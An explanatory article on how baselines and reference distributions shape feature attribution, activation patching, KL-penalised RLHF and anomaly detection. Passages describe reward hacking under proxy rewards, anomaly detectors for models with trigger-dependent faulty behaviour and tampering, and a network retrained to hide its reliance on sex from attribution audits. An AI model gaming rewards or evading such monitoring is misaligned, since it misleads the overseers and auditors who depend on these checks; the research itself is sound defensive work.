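# How the choice of baseline or reference distribution shapes results in interpretability, RLHF and anomaly detection

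## What a reference distribution is and where four methods use one

A reference distribution is the set of inputs, activations (the numbers a neural network computes internally as it runs) or outputs with which a method compares the case it is examining. A single fixed reference, such as an all-black image, counts as a distribution with all its weight on one point. Researchers make such comparisons to find which parts of an input drove a prediction, to find which parts of a network produce a behaviour, to keep a language model from changing too much in training, and to flag outputs that a model produced in an unusual way. The researcher chooses the reference, often by accepting a default, and a different choice can change the result even when the model stays the same.

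Whether a heater uses "a lot of power" depends on both its wattage and what the speaker is comparing it with. A 1,500-watt heater uses a lot compared with a light bulb, little compared with an electric shower, and about the usual amount compared with other portable heaters.

The same thing happens with language models. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence without changing its meaning, 14.1% of the answers changed. The model therefore seems sensitive to gender when the reference is the unedited question, but shows no particular sensitivity to it when the reference is a paraphrase. A clear gender effect remained under this stricter comparison on another task, classifying occupations from short biographies.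 Yang and colleagues argue that a reference is needed, but not that it has to be a paraphrase.

### Feature attribution

Feature attribution divides a model's output for one input among the features of that input: the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence, the entries on a loan form. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the task relative to a second input, the baseline, which stands for "this feature is absent". Their reasoning is that people who blame a cause implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it. For image recognition they propose a black image. If f(x) is the model's output for the input x, and x′ is the baseline, the attributions a₁ to aₙ add up to a difference:

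a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

Methods divide this difference in different ways, and the next section covers the formulas. Most of them require a choice of x′. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the common choices: all zeros, the population mean, a sample from the training data, or something suited to the type of data, such as a blurred copy of an image. When the reference is a whole distribution, the average output over that distribution, E(f(x)), replaces f(x′). *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) says that attributions based on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, then explain why the output is f(x) rather than E(f(x)). The same paper notes that there may be no actual input whose output equals that average.

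*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) shows how the choice of reference group changes the explanation for a rejected loan. A model gave a high-income applicant a default-risk score of 0.28, high enough for rejection. In a comparison with all applicants, who averaged 0.14, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received an attribution of 0.00. In a comparison with accepted applicants, who averaged 0.05, the same three features received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts received the largest attribution both times. An applicant who saw only the first comparison would conclude that credit score had nothing to do with the rejection. That answer would mislead an applicant who wants to know what separates them from people who got the loan.

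### Activation patching

Activation patching makes a similar comparison inside the network. Most current language models are transformers, which receive text as tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another, and a small network (an MLP) that processes every position separately. The model computes a probability for each possible next token from the last layer's activations.

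To patch an activation is to run the model while replacing one internal value with another, and to see how the output changes:

effect of a component = output with the component's value replaced − normal output

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give an example in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replaces the output of one MLP with its saved output from the Louvre run. If the model's scores shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", that MLP has something to do with landmarks and their locations. The researcher repeats this for every layer.

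The Louvre prompt is a counterfactual input. It is close to the original input but differs in the respect under study, and its activations serve as replacements. If we use the Italian prompt "Il Colosseo è dentro" instead, the same procedure locates the components that track language. The procedure can't detect components that respond identically to both prompts. For instance, swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a sentence about who leads which country reveals the parts of the model that deal with those two people, but misses whatever part determines that the answer should be a country. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), an analysis of how models answer multiple-choice questions, therefore states that the counterfactual prompt "essentially defines the task".

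Researchers often want to remove a component's contribution altogether, which is called ablation. They may replace it with zero, a mean, a value from another input, or a fitted constant. A later section explains how these options differ. A replacement can push the network off-distribution, into a state unlike any that occurred in training, so that the output changes for reasons that have little to do with the component's normal function. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer values from a second prompt partly because these tend to disturb the network less than zeros or means do.

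Researchers also use ablation to test claims about circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that they claim is enough to produce a given behaviour. They ablate everything outside the circuit and measure its faithfulness, meaning how closely it still reproduces the full model's behaviour. The faithfulness score therefore depends on the replacement values as well as on the circuit.

### Training with a KL penalty

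In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, and a second model learns to predict their preferences. The developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the second one scores highly. That score is a proxy reward, which training maximises as a stand-in for what the designers want. Maximising it too far produces strange outputs. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) mentions repeated text, sudden changes of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but extremely wrong.

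Developers therefore subtract a penalty for departing from a reference policy, also called the base policy. ("Policy" is the field's word for a model regarded as a chooser of outputs.) Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, gave an early version for language models. With r for the proxy reward, π for the model in training, ρ for the reference policy and β for the weight of the penalty, training maximises

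expected r − β · KL(π ‖ ρ)

The second term contains the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log [P(y) / Q(y)]

The sum runs over all possible outputs y. The measure is zero when P and Q are identical, and it is not symmetric. If P gives two possible replies a 50% chance each and Q gives them 90% and 10%, then with natural logarithms KL(P ‖ Q) is about 0.51 and KL(Q ‖ P) is about 0.37. In RLHF, P is usually the model in training and Q the reference policy. The penalty is then heavy where the model favours text that the reference policy makes very improbable, and much lighter where the model stops producing some of the text that the reference policy produces.

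Lambert writes that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use a penalty of this kind, usually with the instruction-tuned model (the version already taught to follow requests) as the reference, and sometimes with an earlier checkpoint from the same training. The reference policy can also supply qualities that the reward doesn't cover. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge only the style of a text, such as how positive it sounded, and relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic.

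### Anomaly detection

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". In practice, that concept comes from a trusted set, a sample of behaviour that the researcher assumes is normal and that the detector learns from. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) write in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* that the trusted set "serves to define the 'normal' behavior".

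Alignment researchers' interest in anomaly detection goes back to the Alignment Research Center's 2022 proposal, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Its example is a diamond in a vault watched by a camera. Normally the camera shows the diamond because the diamond is there, but someone who tampers with the camera can produce the same picture for a different reason. The proposed method finds the normal reason on a training set without tampering, then tests whether that reason still applies on each new input.

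A simple detector measures distance. It computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of some set of measurements over the trusted set, and gives each new case x the score

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

This is the Mahalanobis distance. For a single measurement, it is the number of standard deviations from the mean; for several, it also accounts for how they vary together. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used it on models trained to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and by a faulty rule when the name was Bob. The trusted set, which the paper calls the "reference distribution", held Alice's easy questions, and the test was to tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, repeated the design with more names, using the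 easiest quarter of questions as the trusted set and the hardest quarter for testing. The gap in difficulty is deliberate, since in practice people may only be able to vouch for a model's answers to easy questions. However, it also means that even hard questions the model answers normally are some distance from the trusted set.

### The common form

Each of these procedures takes two arguments, the case under examination and a reference R.

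| Method | Case examined | Reference R | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | an input and the model's prediction for it | a baseline, or a distribution of inputs | shares of the difference between two outputs |
| Activation patching | a component during one run | a replacement value | a change in the output |
| KL-penalised training | a model in training | the reference policy | a penalised reward, and in the end a new model |
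| Anomaly detection | a new input or output | the trusted set | a distance |

People usually report a result without naming the reference they compared the case with. They say, for example, that credit score played no part in a rejection, that a layer stores the locations of landmarks, or that an output is anomalous. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they ask researchers to publish those assumptions along with the scores.

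*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, a position paper by Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), independently supports looking at such methods side by side. They compare feature attribution with component attribution (which includes activation patching) and with data attribution, which tries to trace a model's behaviour to individual training examples. They find the same techniques in all three: perturbing something and watching the output, taking gradients, and fitting a linear approximation. Shapley values, for example, have been applied to input features, training data and neurons. They acknowledge the opposing view that these fields have done well by developing separately, each with its own purposes and standards of comparison, and they concede that their three categories leave some methods out.

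Their argument concerns technique and does not extend to RLHF or anomaly detection, though the link to detection is easy to see. Lyons Keenan and colleagues build their detector from influence functions, a data attribution tool, and flag an output when no trusted example accounts for it. Some of the detectors in Johnston and colleagues' study use the estimated effects of replacing attention heads' activations with mean values as their measurements. These detectors depend on two references, the mean activation and the trusted set.

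In data attribution, too, changing the comparison can change the results even when nobody has made an error. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) ranks training examples by the exact effect of deleting them and by the exact effect of giving them more weight. The rankings differ even though both are exact, because they answer different questions. Some of the changes tested in the paper made almost no difference, so the size of the effect has to be measured case by case.

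In RLHF, R affects which model training produces, whereas in attribution, patching and detection it affects what people conclude about an existing model. A poor choice of R in those three methods leads to a wrong or irrelevant conclusion, which someone else can correct by rerunning the analysis with a different R. In RLHF, two developers who use the same reward but different reference policies may end up with models that behave differently, and later analysis can't remove that difference.

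### Choosing, estimating and weighting a reference

Three questions about R are easy to confuse: which reference to use, how well a finite sample represents it, and how much weight to give it.

Merrick and Taly want the person who asks for an explanation to choose the reference distribution consciously, and they treat sampling from it as a separate matter with its own error bars. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, they estimated how much the hour of the day contributed to one prediction of 210 rentals. With 100 reference inputs, the 95% confidence interval ran from −36 to 15, so even the sign was uncertain. With the full test set, it ran from 0.0 to 5.1. The official implementation of KernelSHAP, a popular attribution method, warns users who supply more than 100 references. More data narrows this kind of interval but doesn't show whether the full test set was the right group to compare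 with. The rejected applicant above would face that problem with a sample of any size.

The weight given to R is set by β in training and by the alarm threshold in detection. Raising a detector's threshold reduces the number of alarms without changing how cases rank by suspicion, whereas a new trusted set can change the ranking. Ziegler and colleagues found that training runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference policy, and for some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a target distance.

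Lowering the penalty weight β and replacing the reference policy both loosen the restraint on a model during training, but they can give different results. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared replacing the reference at intervals with the current model to keeping the original reference and lowering β step by step. The β schedule was one under which both methods would in theory reach the same policy if every stage ran to completion. Lowering β worked better than keeping it constant, but not as well as replacing the reference. The paper's explanation is that a fresh reference keeps the model near the region where the reward model had worked well, which a smaller β does not ensure.

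Of the three, the choice of R most resembles what statisticians call a researcher degree of freedom, which is a choice in an analysis that could reasonably have been made differently and that can affect the result. A researcher who tries several references and publishes the most striking result can mislead readers even if every reported number is correct. A researcher who accepts the software's default has also chosen a reference, but without examining the choice.

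## What the mathematics shows about baselines in feature attribution

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value are two of the best-known rules for dividing the difference f(x) − f(x′) among the features. Both require a baseline x′ but do not determine which one to use.

### Two formulas and the total they share out

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced for deep networks, follows a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. At each point on the line it measures how quickly the output changes as feature i changes, and it adds up those rates:

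IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dt

Here t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. A sum of 20 to 300 steps is usually close enough to the integral.

For the Shapley value, suppose that the features join a team one at a time, in random order. Each feature receives the change in the team's value at the moment it joins, averaged over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

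The sum runs over every set S of the other features, n is the number of features, and v(S) is the value assigned to S. A model can't run on only some of its input features, so we have to choose how to define v(S). Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call the simplest option Baseline Shapley. It takes the features in S from x and the rest from x′.

Both rules satisfy completeness, the requirement that attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). Integrated Gradients satisfies it by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and Baseline Shapley does so because the changes in f as features join, in any order, add up to the same difference. For a given model and input, the baseline therefore fixes the total to be divided among the features. It also fixes some of the shares, because a feature with the same value in x and x′ receives zero under both rules. With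 a black baseline, an image's black pixels receive zero even when they form the object being classified, such as a black cat.

For example, suppose a safe-deposit box opens only when two keys are turned. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 if the corresponding key is turned and 0 otherwise. Then f = x₁ · x₂ is 1 when the box opens and 0 when it stays shut. In this example both keys are turned, so x₁ = x₂ = 1.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ | Total |
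|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| average over all four | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/4 |

For the first row, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through the points (t, t). The rate of change of x₁ · x₂ with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals t on this line, and its integral from 0 to 1 is 1/2. For the second row, the first key is already turned at the baseline, so x₁ − x′₁ is zero and the second key receives all the attribution. Similarly, if a bank clerk has already turned the first key when the customer arrives, the customer's key opens the box. Baseline Shapley matches these numbers in every row, and each result is correct for its baseline.

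Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley can disagree even with the same baseline, so choosing a rule is a separate decision from choosing a baseline. For the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change in output to x₁, while Baseline Shapley attributes 1/2 to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result. *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (2026) places both rules in a single family with an adjustable number of features changed at each step, where Baseline Shapley changes the fewest and Integrated Gradients the most.

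Supporters of each rule often appeal to a uniqueness theorem. The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies four properties, among them completeness and equal treatment of interchangeable team members. Integrated Gradients is the only method based on a single path from baseline to input that treats interchangeable features alike. But these theorems hold for any given baseline or function v. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the literature defines v in so many ways, with such different results, that the Shapley uniqueness result is meaningless for explaining models.

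In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues believed that most deep networks have a natural baseline. They first required the model's score at the baseline to be close to zero, so that the attributions can be treated as shares of the output itself. They recognized that this was too weak, because a tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can bring its "elephant" score to zero. If that picture were the baseline, the attributions for an elephant picture would partly reflect the microscope. So they also required the baseline to contain no signal. A black image and an image of random noise both meet this condition, and they preferred black partly because it can make edges look cleaner. For text they used a vector of zeros, which doesn't correspond to any actual text.

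### What it means for a feature to be absent

When the reference is a whole distribution, a further choice appears. To compute v(S), the features outside S must take values from somewhere, and there are two main ways to draw them. The interventional version (also called marginal) draws them without regard to the features in S. The conditional version (also called observational) draws them only from cases that match x on the features in S:

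interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

The two agree when the features are statistically independent. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a minimal case in which they don't. The model is f = x₁ and ignores x₂ completely. In the data, however, x₂ always equals x₁, and both are 0 or 1 with equal chance. At the input (1, 1) the values are:

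| Features known | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1/2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ in the third row. The conditional version treats x₂ = 1 as evidence that x₁ = 1, so x₂ receives 1/2 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second. The interventional attributions are (1/2, 0), and the conditional ones are (1/4, 1/4). Both pairs sum to 1/2, but the conditional version assigns half of that to x₂, which the model never uses.

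Janzing and colleagues regard this as a flaw in the conditional version, on causal grounds. A program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations among the things those inputs describe, so their argument doesn't require any knowledge of causes outside the computer. To learn what one input does, an analyst should set it by hand and let the others vary as they usually do, which is what the interventional formula computes. Observing x₂ = 1 is different from setting it, because the observation also changes what we should expect of x₁.

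*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) argues for the conditional version. Drawing features independently combines values from unrelated cases, so the explanation depends on how the model behaves on inputs that never occur. In the example above, the interventional calculation evaluates the model at (0, 1), an impossible input. As a result, it explains f by x₁ alone and a second model, g = x₂, by x₂ alone, even though the two models give the same output on every real case. The conditional version gives (1/4, 1/4) for both.

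Frye and colleagues showed that a developer could exploit this. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, and then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The second network made the same predictions as the first on 98.5% of the data, yet the interventional attribution for sex fell to zero. The conditional attributions for the two networks were similar. The interventional result is correct in that the second network no longer uses the entry for sex. But the network relies on other features that correlate with sex, and an auditor looking for discrimination would want to know about those correlations.

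In another of their experiments, the data had 20 features, and each outlier was abnormal in the first five. A detector found the outliers perfectly. The interventional explanations failed to rank those five features highest in a quarter of cases when noise was minimal and in two thirds when it was greatest. The conditional explanations failed far less often. The splicing itself produced inputs that looked like outliers, even when it left out the five abnormal features. However, the experiment favors the conditional version because it defines the right answer by how the data arose rather than by what the detector computes.

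Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose, and they tested one case on each side. In the first, a model of loan defaults, they changed each applicant's features to the average one by one, starting with the feature that had the highest attribution. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional attribution, βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), is exactly how much the score falls when the feature is set to its average. The test does show that the interventional version suits an applicant who wants to know which inputs to change.

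Their second case was a search for genes that affect how leukaemia patients respond to a drug. They simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. The conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional ones, because they also gave credit to correlated genes that the model had dropped. This is useful to a biologist, who needs the model only to find the genes. Training the model with a different penalty also helped, because it spread the weights over correlated genes and the interventional attributions then reflected the correlations better.

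The conditional version is also hard to apply because it needs the distribution of the missing features given the known ones, which analysts rarely know. Sundararajan and Najmi show that estimating it directly from the training data can make the attributions meaningless. If no other case shares any exact value with x, learning a single feature narrows the data down to x itself. Whichever feature joins first receives the whole difference from the average, and every feature is equally likely to join first, so all features receive equal attributions, whatever the model computes. Adding a tiny amount of noise to a data set of 442 diabetes patients was enough to produce this result. Averaging over similar patients avoids the problem, but the analyst must then decide how similar they have to be.

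Practice is still divided between the conditional and interventional versions. SHAP, the most widely used Shapley software, was originally defined with the conditional version but approximated it with the interventional one. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP and similar tools use the interventional version by default, and *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports the same of the most common open-source packages. Yet *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as the standard.

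### The baseline as part of the question

Philosophers have an account of why such answers can differ without contradicting one another. Bas van Fraassen, in *The Scientific Image* (1980), and Peter Lipton, in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), argued that a request for an explanation often has the form "why this rather than that?", even when the speaker leaves out "rather than that". The answer to why Adam ate the apple depends on whether the alternative is that Eve ate it, that Adam ate a pear, or that Adam left it alone. Lipton added that a good answer cites a difference between the two cases, since something they share can't explain why one happened and not the other.

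On this reading, the baseline is the "that" in the question. Both attribution formulas meet a version of Lipton's condition, because they assign zero to any feature that is the same in x and x′. Sundararajan and Najmi apply this to a rejected loan applicant. The applicant can't change their age, so an analyst can set the baseline's age to the applicant's own, and the explanation will include only things the applicant could change.

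Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, observes that any background distribution corresponds to some contrastive question, and that the issue is whether the analyst intends that question. In Merrick and Taly's loan example, the rejected applicant may not have been asking for a comparison with all applicants.

The contrastive reading doesn't always determine a baseline, though. People usually state the alternative as a different *output*, but the formulas need a different *input*. The question "Why did the box open rather than stay shut?" doesn't specify one, because the box stays shut at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and these baselines gave three different answers. Sundararajan and Najmi also acknowledge that choosing a baseline takes effort and that sometimes no choice is compelling, in which case they suggest drawing baselines at random and averaging.

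### Expected Gradients

Expected Gradients, which Gabriel Erion and colleagues proposed in 2021, applies that idea to Integrated Gradients. It computes the attributions for many baselines drawn from a population P, usually the training data, and takes the mean:

EGᵢ(x) = E[IGᵢ(x; x′)], with x′ drawn from P

As with any reference distribution, the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baselines, here E[f(X)]. Each baseline is a real case, and no single odd baseline can dominate the result. The last row of the safe-deposit box table shows Expected Gradients when the four corners are equally common.

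The analyst still has to choose P. Suppose, following an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, that each key is turned half the time but the two are always turned together. Only the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 1) then occur, so the average output rises from 1/4 to 1/2, and the attributions fall from (3/8, 3/8) to (1/4, 1/4), even though the box and how often each key is turned have not changed.

An average over baselines can also be hard to interpret. In the four-corner version, a quarter of the weight falls on (1, 1), where the box is already open, so there is nothing to explain. The other three baselines each correspond to a different question. The average is a fair summary of how this case differs from a randomly chosen one, but few people who ask why a box opened want to know that.

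### Neutral predictions

*Canonical Integrated Gradients* (Hentschel, 2026) also averages over baselines, but only uses real data points for which the model predicts a neutral value, f₀. The method is meant to explain why the model predicts f(x) rather than f₀, a question Hentschel considers canonical. For a model that predicts a quantity, f₀ is the average outcome, which is the best prediction without any information about the case. For a classifier, f₀ is the overall class frequencies. Many inputs produce the neutral prediction, and together they form the reference distribution.

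Few cases in a data set will have exactly the neutral prediction, f₀, so the method gives each case a weight that falls quickly as its prediction moves away from f₀. It then adjusts the weights slightly to make the weighted average prediction exactly f₀, and uses them to average the Integrated Gradients over the cases.

Hentschel's worked example has two independent, normally distributed features and the model f = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂. The average output is 2, but the output at the average input, (0, 0), is 1. Suppose we want to explain the prediction for that average input.

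| Reference | Average output of reference | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the average input | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| all the data (Expected Gradients) | 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| neutral cases only | 2 | −0.56 | −0.44 | −1 |

With the average input as the baseline, there is no difference to explain, although the prediction is one point below the model's average. With either of the other two references, there is one point to explain, but it is divided differently between the features. Cases with a neutral prediction tend to have a higher x₂ than the data as a whole, so an x₂ of zero is low by comparison. In this example, the attributions also vary nearly four times less across neutral baselines than across randomly chosen ones, so fewer neutral baselines are needed for a stable estimate.

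The method narrows the choice of baseline considerably for the question it starts from, but it can't define "neutral" without a population. If a bank starts to attract riskier applicants, the average predicted risk rises, and an applicant whose prediction hasn't changed receives a different explanation. The population matters even among cases with the same output. Hentschel's Shapley paper permits "shut" as the neutral state of the safe-deposit box when some other output level is the meaningful one. If customers always turn the first key and often forget the second, every neutral case is (1, 0), and the second key gets all the credit. In a bank where customers forget the first key instead, the first key gets all the credit.

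Defining f₀ involves further choices. Hentschel's general definition is the constant prediction that minimises the model's loss. This is the mean for squared error but the median for absolute error, and the two can differ widely for house prices. Hentschel's two papers define neutrality differently for classifiers. *Canonical Integrated Gradients* uses the class frequencies, while the Shapley paper averages the model's raw scores. If a two-class model gives half its cases a probability of 50% and the other half 98%, and these probabilities are accurate, the first definition sets the neutral point at 74% and the second at 87.5%.

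Hentschel accepts that other questions need other populations. Explaining a baby girl's predicted height, for instance, may require comparing her with other girls. Hentschel calls such questions contextual because they bring in additional information. But the average over everybody in a data set also depends on a decision about whom to include. The Shapley version still requires a choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values because, although every reference case is real, the calculation combines its features with those of x.

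### Maximum entropy in output space

Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, look for a reference that doesn't depend on a population. Their method, Fisher–Rao Integrated Gradients, defines "no information" as an output that gives each of the C classes the same probability, 1/C. This distribution has the highest possible entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

The method plots a route from the model's predicted probabilities for the image to the uniform distribution. The square roots of a set of probabilities are the coordinates of a point on a sphere, and the route follows the shortest arc between the points for these two distributions. The method then alters the image in small steps, so that the model's predictions roughly follow the route, and adds up the gradients along the way. The baseline is the image the procedure ends on, so nobody specifies one in advance.

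Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods on six image classifiers. Its clearest advantage was on a score that measures how well the sizes of the attributions match the changes in the model's confidence as pixels return to a blurred image. FRInGe had the highest average on five of the six classifiers, including ResNet-18, where it scored 0.597 against 0.443 for ordinary Integrated Gradients. BlurIG, which works by blurring the image, did best on two scores that mainly test the ranking of pixels. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that it may have benefited because the test also removes pixels by blurring them. The test therefore has its own baseline, and a high score is partly evidence of agreement with it.

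The uniform distribution needs a list of classes, though not a population. With the classes "cat", "dog" and "car", an uninformative output gives dogs a probability of one third. Replacing "dog" with "terrier" and "spaniel" raises that to one half. Martino and Tschiatschek met this problem in a faster variant, which merges all classes but one into "the rest". Maximum entropy over two outcomes would give each 50%. They kept 1/C for the chosen class, which is sensible, but entropy alone doesn't favour that choice.

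The method also still uses an input baseline, although an algorithm now finds it. This baseline is the final image the algorithm produces, which depends on limits to the size of each step and on a preference for smooth changes. The network's predictions for it may not quite reach the uniform distribution. The attributions add up to the difference between the original image and the final image, and the final image is different for every input. The smoothness preference is there partly because imperceptible changes can alter a network's predictions, which is also why a zero score was too weak a test in 2017. Martino and Tschiatschek call the target distribution an explicit design choice and note that it could instead favour one class, for example to show why the model chose a terrier over a spaniel.

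The two proposals can differ on whether the attributions must explain a rise or a fall in the predicted probability. Suppose that 1% of the people in a screening programme have a disease, and that a model gives one patient a 20% chance of having it. Hentschel's neutral point is 1%, so the attributions must explain a rise, and the patient's risk factors will dominate. FRInGe's neutral point is 50% when there are two classes, which leaves a fall to explain, and the reassuring test results will dominate. A doctor deciding whether to call the patient in for more tests probably wants the first explanation, while one who wonders why the model still predicts that the patient is healthy wants the second.

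## What it means to remove a component from a network

Ablation requires a definition of an absent component, just as feature attribution requires a definition of an absent feature. An attention head or MLP passes a list of numbers to later layers, which can't run if the list is blank. As *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out, transformers have no built-in value that means "missing", so researchers have to choose a replacement. They use six main kinds of replacement.

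| Replacement | What it deletes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | everything the component supplies | nothing |
| Mean over a dataset | whatever varies across the dataset | the component's average value |
| Value resampled from another input in the dataset | information specific to the current input | whatever all inputs in the dataset share |
| Original value plus random noise | some of the information, depending on the strength of the noise | the rest |
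| Value from a counterfactual input | whatever differs between the two inputs | whatever the two inputs share |
| Fitted constant | whatever varies across the dataset | a constant that suits the rest of the network |

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model. A head's output is its average over some dataset plus its deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, while mean ablation removes only the deviation.

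Mean ablation and resampling remove only what varies across the chosen dataset. Suppose a head produces the same output on all English text, and later layers depend on that output. On an English dataset, zero ablation would damage the model, so the head would look important. Mean ablation and resampling would have no effect, because the replacement would equal the original output. If the dataset also contained French text, the head's output would vary, and both methods could detect that later layers depend on it.

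How much zero and mean ablation differ also depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1% of units most involved in various grammatical phenomena and compared the resulting drops in accuracy. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, the drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. Average activations in these models are almost zero, so the two methods replace them with nearly the same values. In GPT-2, where the averages often differ from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

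Adding noise removes an uncertain amount of information. Researchers usually add it to the input token embeddings, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that if the noise is slightly too weak, the model can still recover the right answer.

A researcher chooses what information to delete by choosing the counterfactual input. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". If the counterfactual has the names in the order John, Mary, Mary, the right answer changes to John, and its position changes from the second name to the first. With the order Mary, John, Mary, the answer also changes to John but is still the second name. Values from this second counterfactual delete information about who receives the milk but keep the recipient's position.

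### Two small examples

Suppose a component's value a is 2 or 4 with equal chance. In the first example, the model outputs (a − 3)², which is always 1. In the second, it outputs a itself. We measure the effect of an ablation as the squared difference between the ablated model's output and the full model's output on the same input, averaged over inputs.

| Replacement | Cost when the output is (a − 3)² | Cost when the output is a |
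|---|---|---|
| Zero | 64 | 10 |
| Mean (3) | 1 | 1 |
| Resampled (2 or 4) | 0 | 2 |
| Best constant | 0 | 1 |

In the first example, setting a to zero gives an output of 9 instead of 1, a squared difference of 64. Replacing a with its mean, 3, gives an output of 0, a squared difference of 1. Resampling gives a squared difference of 0 because 2 and 4 both lead to an output of 1. The mean does worse than resampling because a never equals 3. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, mentions a similar case with two neurons whose joint values lie on a circle. Their mean is the centre of the circle, a combination that no input produces.

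In the second example, zero is off by 2 or by 4, so its squared error averages 10. Resampling picks the right value half the time and is off by 2 otherwise, so its squared error averages 2. The mean is always off by 1, so its squared error is 1. Mean ablation therefore gives a larger error than resampling in the first example and a smaller one in the second.

Replacing components with zeros hurts performance the most in both examples, but this is not a general rule either. *Through the Looking Glass* kept only the components of a proposed circuit and replaced everything else. The model's prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. Some components outside the circuit work against the prediction, and zeroing them removes that opposition, so the 33% figure was partly an artefact. When the same study removed the circuit's components and kept the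 rest, the three replacements gave results within seven points of one another.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement value can harm a model's performance. Deletion removes information about the current input that later layers would have used. Spoofing inserts misleading information. The replacement value may lead the model to treat the input as a different one, or may conflict with the other activations in a way that never occurred in training.

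Their example is a classifier with two possible inputs and two labels, where a single component determines the label. Without any information from that component, a sensible model would give each label a probability of 50%, for a KL loss of log 2 (about 0.69). If we insert the component's value from the other input, the model becomes certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite. Both interventions delete the same information, so the difference in loss is due entirely to spoofing.

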